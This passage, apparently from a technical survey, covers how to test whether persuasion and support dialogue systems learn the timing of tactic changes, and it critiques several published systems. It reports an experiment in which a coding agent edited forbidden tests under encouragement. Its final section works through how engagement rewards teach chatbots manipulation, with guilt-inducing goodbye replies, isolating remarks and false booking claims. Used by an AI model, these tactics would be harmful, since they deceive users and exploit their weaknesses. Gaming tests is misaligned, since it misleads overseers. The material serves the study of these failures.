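In the readiness example, the policy that waits for the signal makes its request after one, two or three listening turns, equally often. A request after one turn succeeds with one user in three, and a request after two or three turns succeeds with two in three. When the moments go to random users, the success rate is the average of these:

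(1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 5/9, or about 56%

Shuffling lowers the policy's success from 100% to 56%, compared with 67% for the best fixed schedule. The 44-point fall measures how much the policy's success depends on matching the moment to the user. The shuffled policy does 11 points worse than the best schedule because it varies the moment without using any information. The gain from timing, as defined, is the 33-point difference between the original policy and the best schedule.

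A shuffled policy of this kind is a random mixture of fixed schedules, so it can never outperform the best fixed schedule. A policy can therefore outperform its own shuffled version more easily than it can outperform the best schedule. An overcautious policy, for example, might ask after one turn if it sees the signal then, and otherwise always wait four turns. It would succeed with users who are ready after one or three turns but fail with those who are ready after two.

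| | Waits for the signal | Overcautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Own timing | 100% | 67% |
| Shuffled timing | 56% | 33% |
| Best fixed schedule | 67% | 67% |

Shuffling halves the overcautious policy's success, so its timing depends on the user. But the rule "listen twice, then ask" does as well as the unshuffled policy, so the policy hasn't learned timing in the sense defined here.

If the policy has more than two tactics, the tester should shuffle only when it switches and let it choose each new tactic. Some of the drop in success may still come from unfamiliar situations, such as having to pick a new tactic after one turn of listening when the policy has always listened for at least three.

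Another useful test swaps the moments when the policy changes tactics only between users whose first messages were similar. If success hardly falls, the policy has probably sorted users by their first message and followed a schedule for each type. That may be a good way to choose the moment, but it doesn't use users' later replies.

### Step 4: force both choices from the same point

The most direct way to check a decision is to try both options. The tester saves a conversation at some point h, including the simulated user's hidden state, and continues it many times. In half of these branch rollouts the policy must keep its tactic for one turn, and in the other half it must switch to its preferred alternative. After that turn it chooses freely again. The gain from switching is:

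Δ(h) = average return after a forced switch − average return after a forced keep

CSTPO uses similar branches to train its model, but this test leaves the policy unchanged. A policy with good timing should mostly switch tactics where Δ is positive and keep its current tactic where Δ is negative.

In the readiness example, a user might need three listening turns. After two, a request fails but more listening leads to success, so Δ is −1. When the signal appears, Δ is 0 because the user stays ready for one more turn, and a policy that has to listen again can still succeed by asking one turn later. Δ reaches +1 only after that extra turn. A value near zero may therefore mean that the policy can recover from a short delay, not that the moment is unimportant.

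A fair test averages Δ over users who look the same to the policy, because the saved state includes information that the policy can't see. Suppose four users have written exactly the same messages. Switching would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points for one of them and lower it by 20 for each of the other three. The average is −5 points, so a policy that can't tell these users apart is right to keep its tactic, even though switching would be better for one of them.

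A single rollout of each action is an unreliable way to find the best one. Liu and colleagues saved 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted action once at each. They used temperature zero, a setting at which a language model always picks its most likely next token and should give nearly the same answer each time. Even so, over three repetitions the best action changed at 345 of the 725 points they could compare. Chance may explain these changes. If switching tactics succeeds 50% of the time and keeping the current tactic succeeds 40% of the time, one independent pair of rollouts favours switching 30% of the time, favours keeping 20% of the time and ties 50% of the time.

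Measuring Δ at one point with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 rollouts of each kind. If the two branches share random events and their outcomes correlate at 0.5, about 100 of each are enough. A tester who only wants to know whether the policy's switches help on average can instead run one pair at each of 200 points.

The comparison should use the branches' average returns, not how often each one does better. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one action is better by 0.9 in 11% of cases and worse by 0.1 in the other 89%. That action is usually worse, but its average return is higher by 0.01.

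Each branch also has to run to its natural end. On a customer-service benchmark, Liu and colleagues stopped the branches after a fixed number of turns, and the scoring program gave zero to any conversation that hadn't ended by itself. Handing the customer to a human was the only action that ended the conversation at once, so it was the only one that could score above zero. The trained controller chose it in all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers recognised that this result came from the scoring and drew no conclusion about the controller.

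Forced choices measure one decision at a time, and the gains may not add up over a whole task. At saved points, the phone controller's choices were slightly better than always taking the best fixed action. But when it could override the agent throughout a task, it did so at 93% of decision points and lowered the task score by 0.071. The score rose by 0.034 with a rule that returned control to the agent after the controller proposed the same action three times in a row.

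### Step 5: change only the last reply

This step tests whether the policy notices what the user has just written. The tester takes a saved conversation, writes two versions of the user's last reply and compares the probability of switching:

S = P(switch | interest) − P(switch | resistance)

If a planner gives a probability for each tactic, its probability of switching is one minus the probability it gives the current tactic. Suppose a volunteer has been listening for three turns. If the stranger's last reply is "I doubt the money gets there", the planner switches with probability 0.15. If the reply is "What would my money pay for?", it switches with probability 0.65. S is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.50. A fixed schedule gives an S of 0 at every turn because it ignores the reply.

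The right sign for S depends on the current tactic. Interest should make a listening volunteer more likely to move to a request, while resistance should make a volunteer who is presenting facts more likely to try something else. The tester should write down the expected sign before looking at the results. The two replies should be about equally long, and each needs several paraphrases so that one keyword can't explain the result. A third version, with a remark about the weather for example, shows how much an irrelevant change moves the probability.

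Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 24 pairs of situations. In each pair, the right choice was to look up a missing fact in the version where the agent could find it on the phone, and to ask the user in the version where only the user knew it. The controller preferred looking things up in both versions, so it got none of the pairs right. The same kind of controller had beaten the best fixed action on average, so an average gain is weak evidence that a system responds to a particular fact.

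A large S shows that the policy responds to the reply, but not that the response helps. An edited conversation may also be implausible. If a stranger who has been hostile for five turns suddenly sounds eager, a cautious policy may be right to wait. The tester can check this by repeating step 4 after each version, if the simulated user's hidden state changes along with the reply.

### Step 6: change the users and the simulator

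A policy can pass the first five steps by learning the habits of one simulated population, so the last step repeats the main comparisons with users who become ready sooner or later than those in training.

Suppose users in the readiness example need two, three or four listening turns instead of one, two or three. The policy that waits for the signal still succeeds every time, but the schedule "listen twice, then ask" now succeeds with 33% of users instead of 67%. The tester has to search for the best schedule again, because "listen three times, then ask" reaches 67%. Comparing the policy with the old schedule would make the gain from timing look like 67 percentage points instead of 33.

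The new population must also vary enough that every schedule fails with some users. If everyone is ready after one or two turns, for example, the test is useless.

The second change is to use another simulator, preferably one with a different language model and different rules about patience and repetition. Ma and colleagues call for this check, along with independent evaluators and studies with people. If the policy fails, step 5 can help explain why. The new simulated users may express interest using words that the policy doesn't recognise, or the policy may have relied on a rule, such as "resistance rises after two arguments", that the new simulator doesn't follow.

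Gains can disappear in new situations. When Liu and colleagues tested their controllers on 89 new families of tasks, the small advantage over the best fixed action fell to zero. A policy that passes with several simulators may still reflect the simulators' errors in modeling people, so the next test needs real users.

### Randomising the moment of change with people

Recorded conversations with people can't replace an experiment, because the volunteers may have timed their requests according to how warm each stranger seemed. Fresh and Shin (*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, 2026) point out that a similar problem remains even when researchers randomly assign people to a type of chatbot. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll both meet a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll makes it worse, so the two experience very different amounts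 of rudeness. Their solution is to randomise the next message at a chosen turn, among conversations that have reached a suitable point. The result applies only to such conversations.

Health researchers already use two designs of this kind. Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter (2022) explain both in *MCMTC*, using programmes that help people stop smoking. A sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART) suits changes that unfold over weeks. In the example, researchers randomly assign 400 smokers to an app alone or the app plus daily messages. After two weeks, they randomise the remaining smokers again, this time to either two advice sessions or weekly ones. Everyone else continues as before, and the researchers measure the main outcome at six months.

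A micro-randomised trial suits conditions that change within hours. For example, an app asks people four times a day how strong their urge to smoke is, and after each answer it randomly sends or withholds a message suggesting a way to cope. Researchers compare how often people smoke in the next three hours with and without a message, and can also check whether messages help more when the urge is strong. Each person provides many comparisons, so these trials need fewer participants.

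Some micro-randomised trials also randomise the time. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, a trial of therapy messages, researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six kinds of message or no message, and one of three times of day, every day for 60 days. Participants rated their mood three hours later. Because the message and the time varied independently, the researchers could separate their effects. A planned trial in *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* is closer to a conversation, since it randomises what visitors see at two points where people often lose interest during a single website visit.

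Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, apply the design to AI agents. In one experiment, a coding agent faced tests that sometimes could not all be passed. After each failed attempt, the researchers randomly sent either a neutral note or a message encouraging the agent to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The encouragement raised rule-breaking by an estimated 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the size of this difference is unclear, but the experiment shows how random assignment can be used to estimate the effect of the same message at different moments.

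In a dialogue version, the system could decide at random between turns two and nine whether to keep its tactic or switch, and the trained policy would choose the new tactic after a switch. The immediate outcome would be the person's next reply, which human readers would label as interested, neutral or resistant without knowing what the system did. The final outcome would be any donation the person makes privately after the chat. A check a week later would show whether people regret donating.

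If the system switches with probability e at each decision, and A is 1 for a switch and 0 for a keep, the estimated effect on an outcome Y is the average over all decisions of:

A · Y / e − (1 − A) · Y / (1 − e)

With e = 0.5, outcomes after either choice count equally. If the researchers allow only one switch in five decisions, each outcome after switching tactics counts five times and each outcome after keeping the same tactic counts 1.25 times.

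This effect depends on what happens later in the conversation. Sawarni and colleagues distinguish between the effect of an action when later choices remain random, its effect when no further intervention follows, and the effect of using a policy from start to finish. The first is the easiest to estimate, but it could differ from the effect under the trained policy, because random choices after a good switch may waste the opportunity it created.

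It is hard to judge a whole policy from conversations with randomised choices, because with ten coin flips in a conversation, only about one conversation in 1,024 will match the policy on every choice. Statistical models can still estimate the policy's benefit. In a simulated customer-service task, Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomised conversations to estimate the benefit of nine policies for reviewing an agent's actions. When they ran each policy directly, the measured benefit fell within the estimated interval for eight of the nine. These estimates rely on assumptions about how effects vary with the situation, so the safest final test assigns people at random to the trained policy, the best fixed schedule or the shuffled policy.

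A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) would suit a narrower question, such as whether to abandon an argument that has met resistance. Researchers could randomly assign 400 people to conversations that open with either facts or questions. If half of them show resistance by turn three, the researchers would randomise those 200 again, keeping 100 on the same tactic and switching 100 to a new one. The other 200 would continue as before.

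Any of these designs can mislead if the analysis leaves out people who quit the conversation early. Suppose 100 people experience a switch in tactics and 100 don't, and 20 in each group donate. If 40 leave after the switch and only 10 leave without it, the donation rate among those who stay is 33% with the switch and 22% without. The switch seems to help, although it produced no extra donations and drove people away. The analysis should therefore include everyone the researchers randomised and treat leaving early as a separate outcome.

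A dialogue trial should suspend randomisation when a person shows signs of crisis, asks for urgent help or clearly refuses. Similarly, the app in the smoking trial described by Nahum-Shani and colleagues sends no message while someone is driving. A refusal should end the appeal, even if another tactic might have worked. Participants should know that they are talking to an AI and that its approach varies, and they should be able to withdraw a donation afterwards. Both tactics being compared should be acceptable on current evidence, so a trial shouldn't make a support system give advice when its designers expect the advice to hurt. For emergencies such as a wildfire, researchers can use volunteers in an imagined scenario, as in *DiPS*.

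### Training runs, judges and sample sizes

A tester needs many conversations to judge one trained system, but judging a training method requires several systems trained from different random seeds, because training can turn out well or badly by chance. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, and with ten runs it extends 0.7. If the standard deviation across runs is 3.5 percentage points, the interval is about ±8.7 points with three runs and ±2.5 with ten.

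Selecting the best checkpoint from training also inflates results. In the shopping tests by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, HiPER succeeded 61.4% of the time at its best checkpoints and 56.5% at the end of training. A tester should choose the checkpoint with one set of users and measure success with another.

Conversations based on the same scenario aren't independent evidence. Liu and colleagues split 82 families of tasks into training and test sets in 120 ways. When they accounted for the same families reappearing, the uncertainty intervals became six to eight times wider and included zero. They also ran the unmodified agent twice, and its scores differed by 0.007, which indicates how large a difference noise alone can produce.

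An automatic judge needs a comparison with human judges. Raw agreement can look too good when one answer is common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a language model and a person each label 80% of replies as "not interested", and they agree on 85% of all replies. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance, so κ is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is only moderate agreement.

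The tester should check agreement separately for each system. If two systems each succeed 40% of the time, but the judge mistakes 10% of the first system's failures for successes and 25% of the second's, they will appear to succeed 46% and 55% of the time. A policy trained against a similar judge is especially likely to benefit from such errors.

For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of conversations per system is:

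n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85, which is (1.96 + 0.84)², gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the best schedule succeeds 60% of the time and the trained policy 70%, each must be tested in about 350 conversations. If the rates are 60% and 65%, each must be tested in about 1,470. A tester who makes three such comparisons and wants to limit the overall risk of a false alarm to 5% can replace 7.85 with 10.5, which raises the 350 to about 470.

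The formula assumes that different people meet each system and that each person counts once. Micro-randomised trials need other calculations, such as those in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026). Simulated users can meet both systems from the same starting point, which usually saves conversations. If d is the share of users for whom the two outcomes differ, the number of users is:

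n = 7.85 · [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If each user talks to both systems, about 150 users are enough to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, assuming 20% of users have different outcomes with the two systems. Small improvements still need large tests. Ma and colleagues measured a rise in donations from 42% to 46% in 100 simulated cases. Confirming that rise with separate users for each system would take about 2,400 conversations per system.

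## What published dialogue systems show about timing

Papers on conversational tactics usually report how often a system succeeds, how it divides its turns among tactics and how long its conversations last. These results are evidence about timing only if the paper also links changes of tactic to something the user did, or compares the system with a rule that picks tactics regardless of what the user does.

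Zhang and colleagues designed DiPS to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrives, and they write that it "learns when each persuasion style should be deployed".

### DiPS in three experiments

At every turn, DiPS chooses from five personas, each based on recorded calls with one resident in an earlier study. The Ross persona, for example, gives the language model sample replies from calls with a van driver stranded with elderly passengers. The researchers tested DiPS on residents from the earlier study and on five new ones with similar worries, such as Mary, a 77-year-old who lives alone with her dog and can't drive. They compared it mainly with a plain language model that had basic instructions and no personas.

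| Experiment | DiPS | Plain language model | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated residents | 17 of 27 (63%) | 22 of 27 (81%) | −19 (−42 to +5) |
| People playing residents | 44 of 54 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) | +4 (−11 to +19) |
| Revised simulation | 46 of 50 (92%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | +4 (−8 to +16) |

The intervals treat the conversations as independent, and all three include zero.

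In the second experiment, each participant chose a resident to play and talked to every version of the operator in random order. Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 79% for DiPS and 74% for the plain model. These figures average the residents' success rates equally, so Bob, with three conversations per operator, counts as much as Lindsay, with fifteen. DiPS persuaded Bob in all three conversations and the plain model in one. Without Bob, DiPS and the plain model each succeeded in 41 of 51 conversations. The language model in DiPS was also given the last ten turns of the conversation, while the plain model was given only the last six, so even a real advantage might not have come from the personas.

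In the third experiment, the researchers told the simulated residents what they needed before they would leave. Ross needed a concrete transport plan, and Bob needed a comparison of the risk of staying with the cost of leaving work. The researchers also gave each persona a written strategy that covered residents' likely concerns. A study needs about 880 conversations per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 88% and 92%, and this one had 50.

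DiPS did no better than the plain model with residents outside its training data, although Zhang and colleagues describe it in a conference talk as the most persuasive system for them. When people played these residents, each system succeeded in 24 of 28 conversations. In the revised simulation, both had a reported success rate of 96%. In the talk, they also attribute the poor first result to an unrealistic simulator, but chance could explain why the first two experiments had different results.

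### What one persona could achieve

Other results from the revised simulation suggest how well an operator could do without ever changing persona. The second and fourth rows of this table are totals of the individual results in the paper's appendix.

| How the operator chose a persona | Success |
|---|---|
| DiPS, at every turn | 92% |
| Best persona for each resident, picked afterwards and kept throughout | 90% |
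| At random, at every turn | 71% or 78% |
| Lindsay persona for everyone | 72% |
| Average of all five personas, each kept throughout | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues call the policy behind the 51% figure "mismatched", but the figure includes conversations in which the persona suited the resident. Random choice scored 78% when it took its sample replies from a common pool, and a version of DiPS that did the same scored 86%. With the same set-up as the full DiPS, random choice scored 71%. All these figures need some caution, because the results for individual residents don't reproduce every total. The individual results average 90% for DiPS, and 71% for the random rule with a reported score of 78%.

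The 90% for the best persona is probably too high, since it picks a winner for each resident from five sets of only five conversations. The residents from the earlier study allow a fairer comparison because each already has a persona of their own. When the operator kept that persona throughout, it succeeded in 20 of 25 conversations. With the other four personas, it succeeded in 37 of 100. DiPS succeeded in 22 of 25. Choosing the right persona clearly mattered, but two extra successes can't show that changing it during the conversation helped. (The appendix describes the set-up of the fixed-persona runs inconsistently, so they may also have lacked some of the help that DiPS had.)

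Changing persona at random worked better than keeping a typical persona, probably in part because a random rule eventually tries every persona. With five personas, it has a 74% chance of using any given one within six turns. The simulated residents are instructed to agree once the operator has addressed their concerns, so the right persona may work whenever the operator uses it. In the first experiment, the model playing the resident also saw only the last six turns, so the resident couldn't grow impatient because an approach had lasted longer than that. A system therefore has little to gain from learning timing with these residents.

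In their talk, Zhang and colleagues conclude that "you have to pick the right one each turn" because DiPS performed worse in versions without its sample replies or written strategies. But these versions still chose a persona at every turn. A more direct test would let DiPS choose a persona after the resident's first reply and then keep it. If that version did as well as the full system, the later choices would add nothing. The researchers don't report this test, comparisons with the best fixed schedule or with shuffled timing, or how often DiPS changed persona.

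### Why DiPS had to guess about switching

The training data for DiPS fail the coverage condition because no recorded conversation contains a change of persona. The description by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that each persona appeared only with its own resident. If so, the training data include no examples of how Bob reacts to the Ross persona.

DiPS had to infer both from remarks that sounded alike. Suppose Bob, who wants to keep working, mentions halfway through a call that he is looking after two children. He now sounds like Lindsay, a babysitter who agreed to leave in all 12 of her calls with human operators. DiPS may therefore give the Lindsay persona a high value and switch to it. The switch responds to what Bob wrote, but it assumes he will react to this persona mid-call as Lindsay did when she heard it from the start. DiPS can't allow for the difference because its state leaves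 out the current persona.

DiPS is trained with implicit Q-learning, which normally limits such guesses by learning only from choices in the data. But when DiPS runs, it compares the values of all five personas, including any that no similar resident has heard.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues' talk, DiPS picks the Lindsay persona because its value is 2.44 and the Ross persona's is 2.20. But no correct value can exceed 1, because the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful conversation. The example may be invented, since the Mary in it is waiting for her husband, while the Mary in the study lives alone. If the numbers are real, both values are far too high, and the gap of 0.24 is a poor reason to switch.

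### Tactic shares before and after training

Ma and colleagues report how CSTPO, their method that assigns credit separately to tactics and wording, changed the mix of tactics in three tasks. In their broad grouping, "softening" covers moves such as reassurance, "probing" covers asking for or giving information, and "advancing" covers moves such as requesting money.

| Task | Group | Share before | Share after | Largest changes in single tactics (points) |
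|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Softening | 43.2% | 54.4% | Reassurance +9.5, other moves −7.2, questions −6.0 |
| Donation | Advancing | 25.8% | 33.6% | Donation requests +6.0 |
| Bargaining | Probing | 14.2% | 19.8% | Social talk −5.6, price proposals +4.5 |

These figures are good evidence that reinforcement learning changed which tactics the system uses most, and that the change depended on the task. Ma and colleagues call this "strategy adaptation", but they note that the shares don't show what any tactic contributed. As in the readiness example, the shares also don't show when the system used each tactic.

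Shares can also change just because conversations get shorter. Suppose a system makes three advancing moves in twelve turns, a share of 25%. If training removes three turns of small talk, the same three moves make up 33% of nine turns. This nearly matches the change in the donation task, but the system would have learned only to skip small talk.

The emotional support result is harder to interpret. Training mainly improved the plans that users left with, even though the system spent more of its turns on reassurance and similar moves. Perhaps it learned to comfort people until they were ready for advice, which would be an improvement in timing. But CSTPO also trains the wording, so the advice itself may have improved. Branch rollouts in which the system gives advice a turn earlier or later could distinguish between these explanations.

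### Conversations with hardly any room to switch

In some tests, the conversation ends before timing can matter much. Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues describe a planner that tracks the user's emotions in *DialogXpert*. After each reply, one language model labels the user's emotion and another proposes four suitable tactics. A small network, trained by online Q-learning, then picks one. The results below are from the best language model they tried.

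| Task | Average turns | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 2.03 | 99.5% |
| Emotional support (ESConv) | 2.31 | 98.8% |
| Price negotiation | 2.32 | 97.5% |
| Emotional support (ExTES, a second dataset) | 2.57 | 97.8% |
| Donation | 3.34 | 91.3% |

In a two-turn conversation, the tactic can change only once. With eight tactics, there are only 64 possible sequences, so a tester could try every one and see whether a fixed sequence does as well as the planner. The donation task gives more chances to change tactics, especially with a weaker language model, which needed 5.07 turns on average.

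Such short conversations probably reflect the simulated users more than the planner. Human supporters in ESConv write about 14 messages per conversation, while these simulated users usually count as helped after two or three. The same language model plays the user, writes the system's messages and judges the outcome. Rakib and colleagues also found that a planner trained on ExTES succeeded in 99.4% of ESConv cases, slightly more than the planner trained on ESConv itself. Nearly any sensible order of tactics may pass a test this easy.

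One of their comparisons is more relevant to timing. Without the emotion labels, success in emotional support fell from 98.8% to 96.1% and conversations grew from 2.31 to 3.08 turns. In price negotiation, the buyer's score fell from 0.44 to 0.32. The system therefore seems to benefit from information about the user's reactions, but this information may help it choose a better tactic without helping it choose a better moment to change tactics. The labels also go to the model that assigns the rewards, so removing them changes the training signal as well as the planner's input.

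Rakib and colleagues follow the common practice of treating fewer turns as better. A system that has learned to wait scores worse on this measure, even if listening for two more turns raises its success rate from 90% to 95%.

### The order of tactics

A transition table, which records how often each tactic follows each of the others, is more informative than tactic shares. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) include one for straQ*, an emotional support planner, in *Convert Language Model into a Value-based Strategic Planner*. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on recorded ESConv conversations to estimate the long-term value of each tactic. In one version, the reward was GPT-4's score for each recorded response, from 1 to 5. In the other, the human supporter's tactic earned +1 and a randomly chosen alternative earned −1.

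The straQ* planner mostly moved forwards through ESConv's stages of exploration, comforting and action, so it learned something about their order. This doesn't show that it learned when to change tactics, because a fixed schedule of exploring for three turns, comforting for three and then giving advice would also move forwards every time.

One would need a separate transition table for each kind of user reply to learn about timing. Suppose the planner moves from questions to comforting 40% of the time. It might do so at that rate whatever the user says, or it might do so 80% of the time after the user expresses a feeling and never otherwise. If half of all replies express a feeling, a single transition table would be the same in both cases.

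Wang and colleagues also present a conversation with a man whose drinking has damaged his marriage. The straQ* planner first restates his problem, then reflects his feelings, and finally praises him for cutting down. An untrained language model restates the problem all three times. The comparison makes the trained planner look much more responsive:

| Turn | straQ* tactic | GPT-4's score for straQ* | GPT-4's score for the untrained model |
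|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restatement | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | Reflection of feelings | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Affirmation | 5 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues say that straQ* gives up some immediate reward at the first turn in exchange for a higher long-term return. They give its first choice a value of 10.1 and the untrained model's a value of 8.0. These values match the discounted sums of the scores in the table. With a discount of 0.85, the sum for straQ* is:

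3 + 0.85 × 4 + 0.85² × 5 ≈ 10.0

(Rounding at each step gives 10.1.) The man's messages come from the recording and are the same whatever either system writes, so the first restatement can't have made him more open at the second turn. The higher total shows that GPT-4 preferred the planner's second and third responses, not that the first restatement made them more effective. The third response fits well because the man has just said that he is drinking less, but we can't tell from one conversation how often the planner manages this.

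### When to present search results

Some of the best evidence about timing comes from an older system with a narrower task, a voice-controlled music player for drivers that Rieser and Lemon (2011) studied in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*. After a driver asks for music, the system can present what it has found or ask another question to narrow the search. If it waits too long to present the results, the questions become tiresome, but if it presents them too early, the driver faces a long list. In one recorded conversation, a driver asked for music by Björk and got 43 items on a screen.

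The researchers began with a small experiment in which six people secretly played the part of the system for 21 users in a driving simulator. This produced only 177 decisions about how to present results. The human operators sometimes showed too much and sometimes waited too long. Those with the highest ratings varied their behaviour most between sessions, while the two with the lowest showed no significant variation. This suggests that adapting to the situation helps, but six operators are too few to be sure.

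Rieser and Lemon used these recordings to build simulated users, a model of speech recognition errors and a reward based on users' ratings. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy for when to present results, how many to present, and whether to use speech or the screen. The policy's input was well suited to the timing decision because it included the number of matching songs, how many questions the system had already asked, how long the conversation had lasted and how the user had responded to earlier lists.

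The learned policy earned about 50 times as much reward in simulation as a policy that copied the average human operator, and almost 18 times as much with real users. These ratios are less impressive than they sound because they depend on where the reward scale puts zero. For example, a reward of 18 is 18 times a reward of 1, but adding 100 points to both gives 118 and 101, which differ by only about 17%. The users' own ratings, which are easier to interpret, were about 10% higher for the learned policy.

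This is stronger evidence than a success rate against a simulated user, because the system explicitly decided when to act, its input contained relevant information, and the benefit carried over to people. A fixed schedule also suits the task poorly, since no set number of questions works for both a search that leaves two songs and one that leaves 43. Still, beating a copy of the average operator doesn't prove that the policy would beat the best fixed schedule. The system also learned how many songs to present and in what form, so timing may account for only part of the improvement.

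The task is easier than persuasion in one important respect, because a music player can count the matching songs exactly, while a volunteer has to guess from a few words whether a stranger is ready to donate. Rieser and Lemon's result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce useful decisions about when to act if the signal is clear, but it is weaker evidence for cases where the signal is ambiguous.

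### Persisting after resistance

A listener's resistance is a natural time to change tactics, but language models don't always do so. In *ChatCLIDS* (Yao, Chafekar and colleagues, 2025), models played nurses who encouraged simulated patients with type 1 diabetes to try an automated insulin system, choosing from 31 tactics. The patients rated their own willingness from 1 to 10 after each message. The models received instructions but no training for this task, so the results show how models behave before any reinforcement learning on such conversations.

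In the longest tests, the nurse met the same patient ten times, for up to 24 turns per visit. After each visit, it wrote a critique of its own approach that it could use at the next one. Clinical experts reviewed four complete cases from two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They found o4-mini's critiques more reasonable, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to persist with tactics that weren't working. Both models were inflexible when patients resisted repeatedly. A sample entry from the review form describes a nurse who kept telling stories after storytelling failed on the first visit, because its own critique had recommended more of them.

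The overall scores did not reveal this problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.7 points in the ten-visit test, second among seven models. o4-mini came first with 46.5, and GPT-4o scored 17.8. A model can persist with a failing tactic and still do better than most of the other models, perhaps because it writes better messages or starts with better tactics. Yao and colleagues write that models of this kind can learn to drop approaches that failed earlier. Four cases are too few to establish how often models persist with a failing tactic and how often they drop it.

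Asking a model to think about its tactic helped within a single visit. In one version of the test, the nurse had to name and justify a tactic before writing each message. The score is the share of the remaining distance to full willingness that the patient covers, so a patient who moves from 4 to 7 out of 10 scores 0.5. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.21 to 0.49. With the most resistant patients, it rose only from −0.23 to −0.08, so these patients still ended up slightly less willing than they started. Naming a tactic seems to improve the choice of tactic, but these scores don't show that the nurse changed tactics at better moments.

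Inflexibility can also show when people behave unexpectedly. In the DiPS study, language-model operators succeeded in 77% to 84% of conversations when participants followed the expected script, but in only 47% to 60% when they raised new demands or otherwise departed from it. Part of this gap may be because people who raise new demands are harder to persuade. Zhang and colleagues also found that some failures had little to do with tactics. In one failed call, the plain language model told Ross that no vehicle was available and he had to get out on his own. A human operator had persuaded him in an earlier call by promising to send a van.

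Persisting is a mistake only if another tactic would have worked better, and the experts' review can't establish that. The instructions for ChatCLIDS's most resistant patients describe them as very hard to persuade "no matter what", so a nurse who changes tactics with them may do no better than one who repeats the same story. Branch rollouts from the point where a tactic failed could measure how much better, if at all, switching works than persisting.

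## How rewards for engagement lead to manipulation

A system can time its tactics well and still harm users if harmful tactics earn more reward. The danger is greatest when the reward comes from users' reactions. An engagement reward depends on how long, how often or how approvingly people use the system. The system can increase this reward by serving users better, or by changing them so that the same service earns more.

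Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, not by giving them reasons they would accept. A good tutor, for example, changes a student without manipulating them. An engagement reward counts the user's reaction regardless of what produced it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on such a reward creates an incentive to influence the user by any means available.

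The reward depends on the message m and on the user's state of mind x:

r = R(x, m)

In a single exchange, the system has to take x as it finds it, though it can still deceive, for example by claiming to have booked a flight. In a longer conversation, each message also affects the next x, so it can pay to prepare the ground first. Suppose a companion app gets a thumbs-up on 20% of its messages. A remark such as "your friends never really listen to you" gets one only 10% of the time, but it makes the user more dependent on the app, which raises the rate to 25% for every later message. With a discount γ, the remark changes the expected return over ten turns by:

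−0.10 + 0.05 × (γ + γ² + … + γ⁹)

With γ = 0.95, the remark gains 0.25, and with γ = 0.5, it loses 0.05. A system that optimizes only for the next reaction would never make the remark.

A longer horizon can also discourage manipulation, because falsely telling a user "your flight is booked" earns approval only until the user reaches the airport. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves, but in their experiments, training over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two, perhaps because the longer training was unstable. The claim that long horizons teach systems to prepare users for later manipulation therefore rests mostly on theory.

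### What each reward encourages

| Reward for | Honest way to earn it | Manipulative way to earn it | Moment that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Being interesting or useful | Holding back answers, making it awkward to leave | When the user is about to go |
| Return visits | Helping with a recurring need | Encouraging dependence, leaving a story unfinished | The end of a conversation, after a long build-up |
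| Approval clicks | Giving good answers | Flattering the user, hiding mistakes | Just before the user is likely to click |
| Agreement | Giving sound reasons | Making false claims, applying pressure | Around the request |

These rewards can conflict. A warm farewell may earn a click but ends the conversation, while a reply that makes it awkward to leave may prolong the conversation but discourage the user from returning. Return visits probably come closest to measuring lasting value, but they are the hardest to train on. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual responses.

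### A reply used only at goodbyes

Suppose users of a companion app leave with a probability of 0.05 on each turn and always say goodbye first. Conversations then last 1/0.05 = 20 turns on average. If the app learns to answer goodbyes with a guilt-inducing reply that keeps 30% of these users in the conversation, the probability of leaving falls to 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. The average conversation grows by 43%, to 1/0.035 = 28.6 turns, even though the app uses the tactic on only 5% of turns.

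Nearly all of this gain comes from timing. If the app used the same guilt reply on a random 5% of turns, it would respond to only one goodbye in twenty with guilt, and conversations would average 20.3 turns even if guilt did no harm at other moments. The app would use guilt just as often as if it saved it for goodbyes. Using guilt on every turn would cover every goodbye, but it would probably also drive people away. If it doubled the chance of a goodbye to 10% per turn, conversations would average only 14.3 turns.

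An app that changes tactics when the user says goodbye has learned timing in the full sense. Its switches depend on the user, and they work better than any fixed schedule because no schedule can predict when the goodbye will come. This timing is much easier to learn than when to ask for a donation, because a goodbye is easy to recognize, comes up in many conversations, and the next turn shows whether the reply worked.

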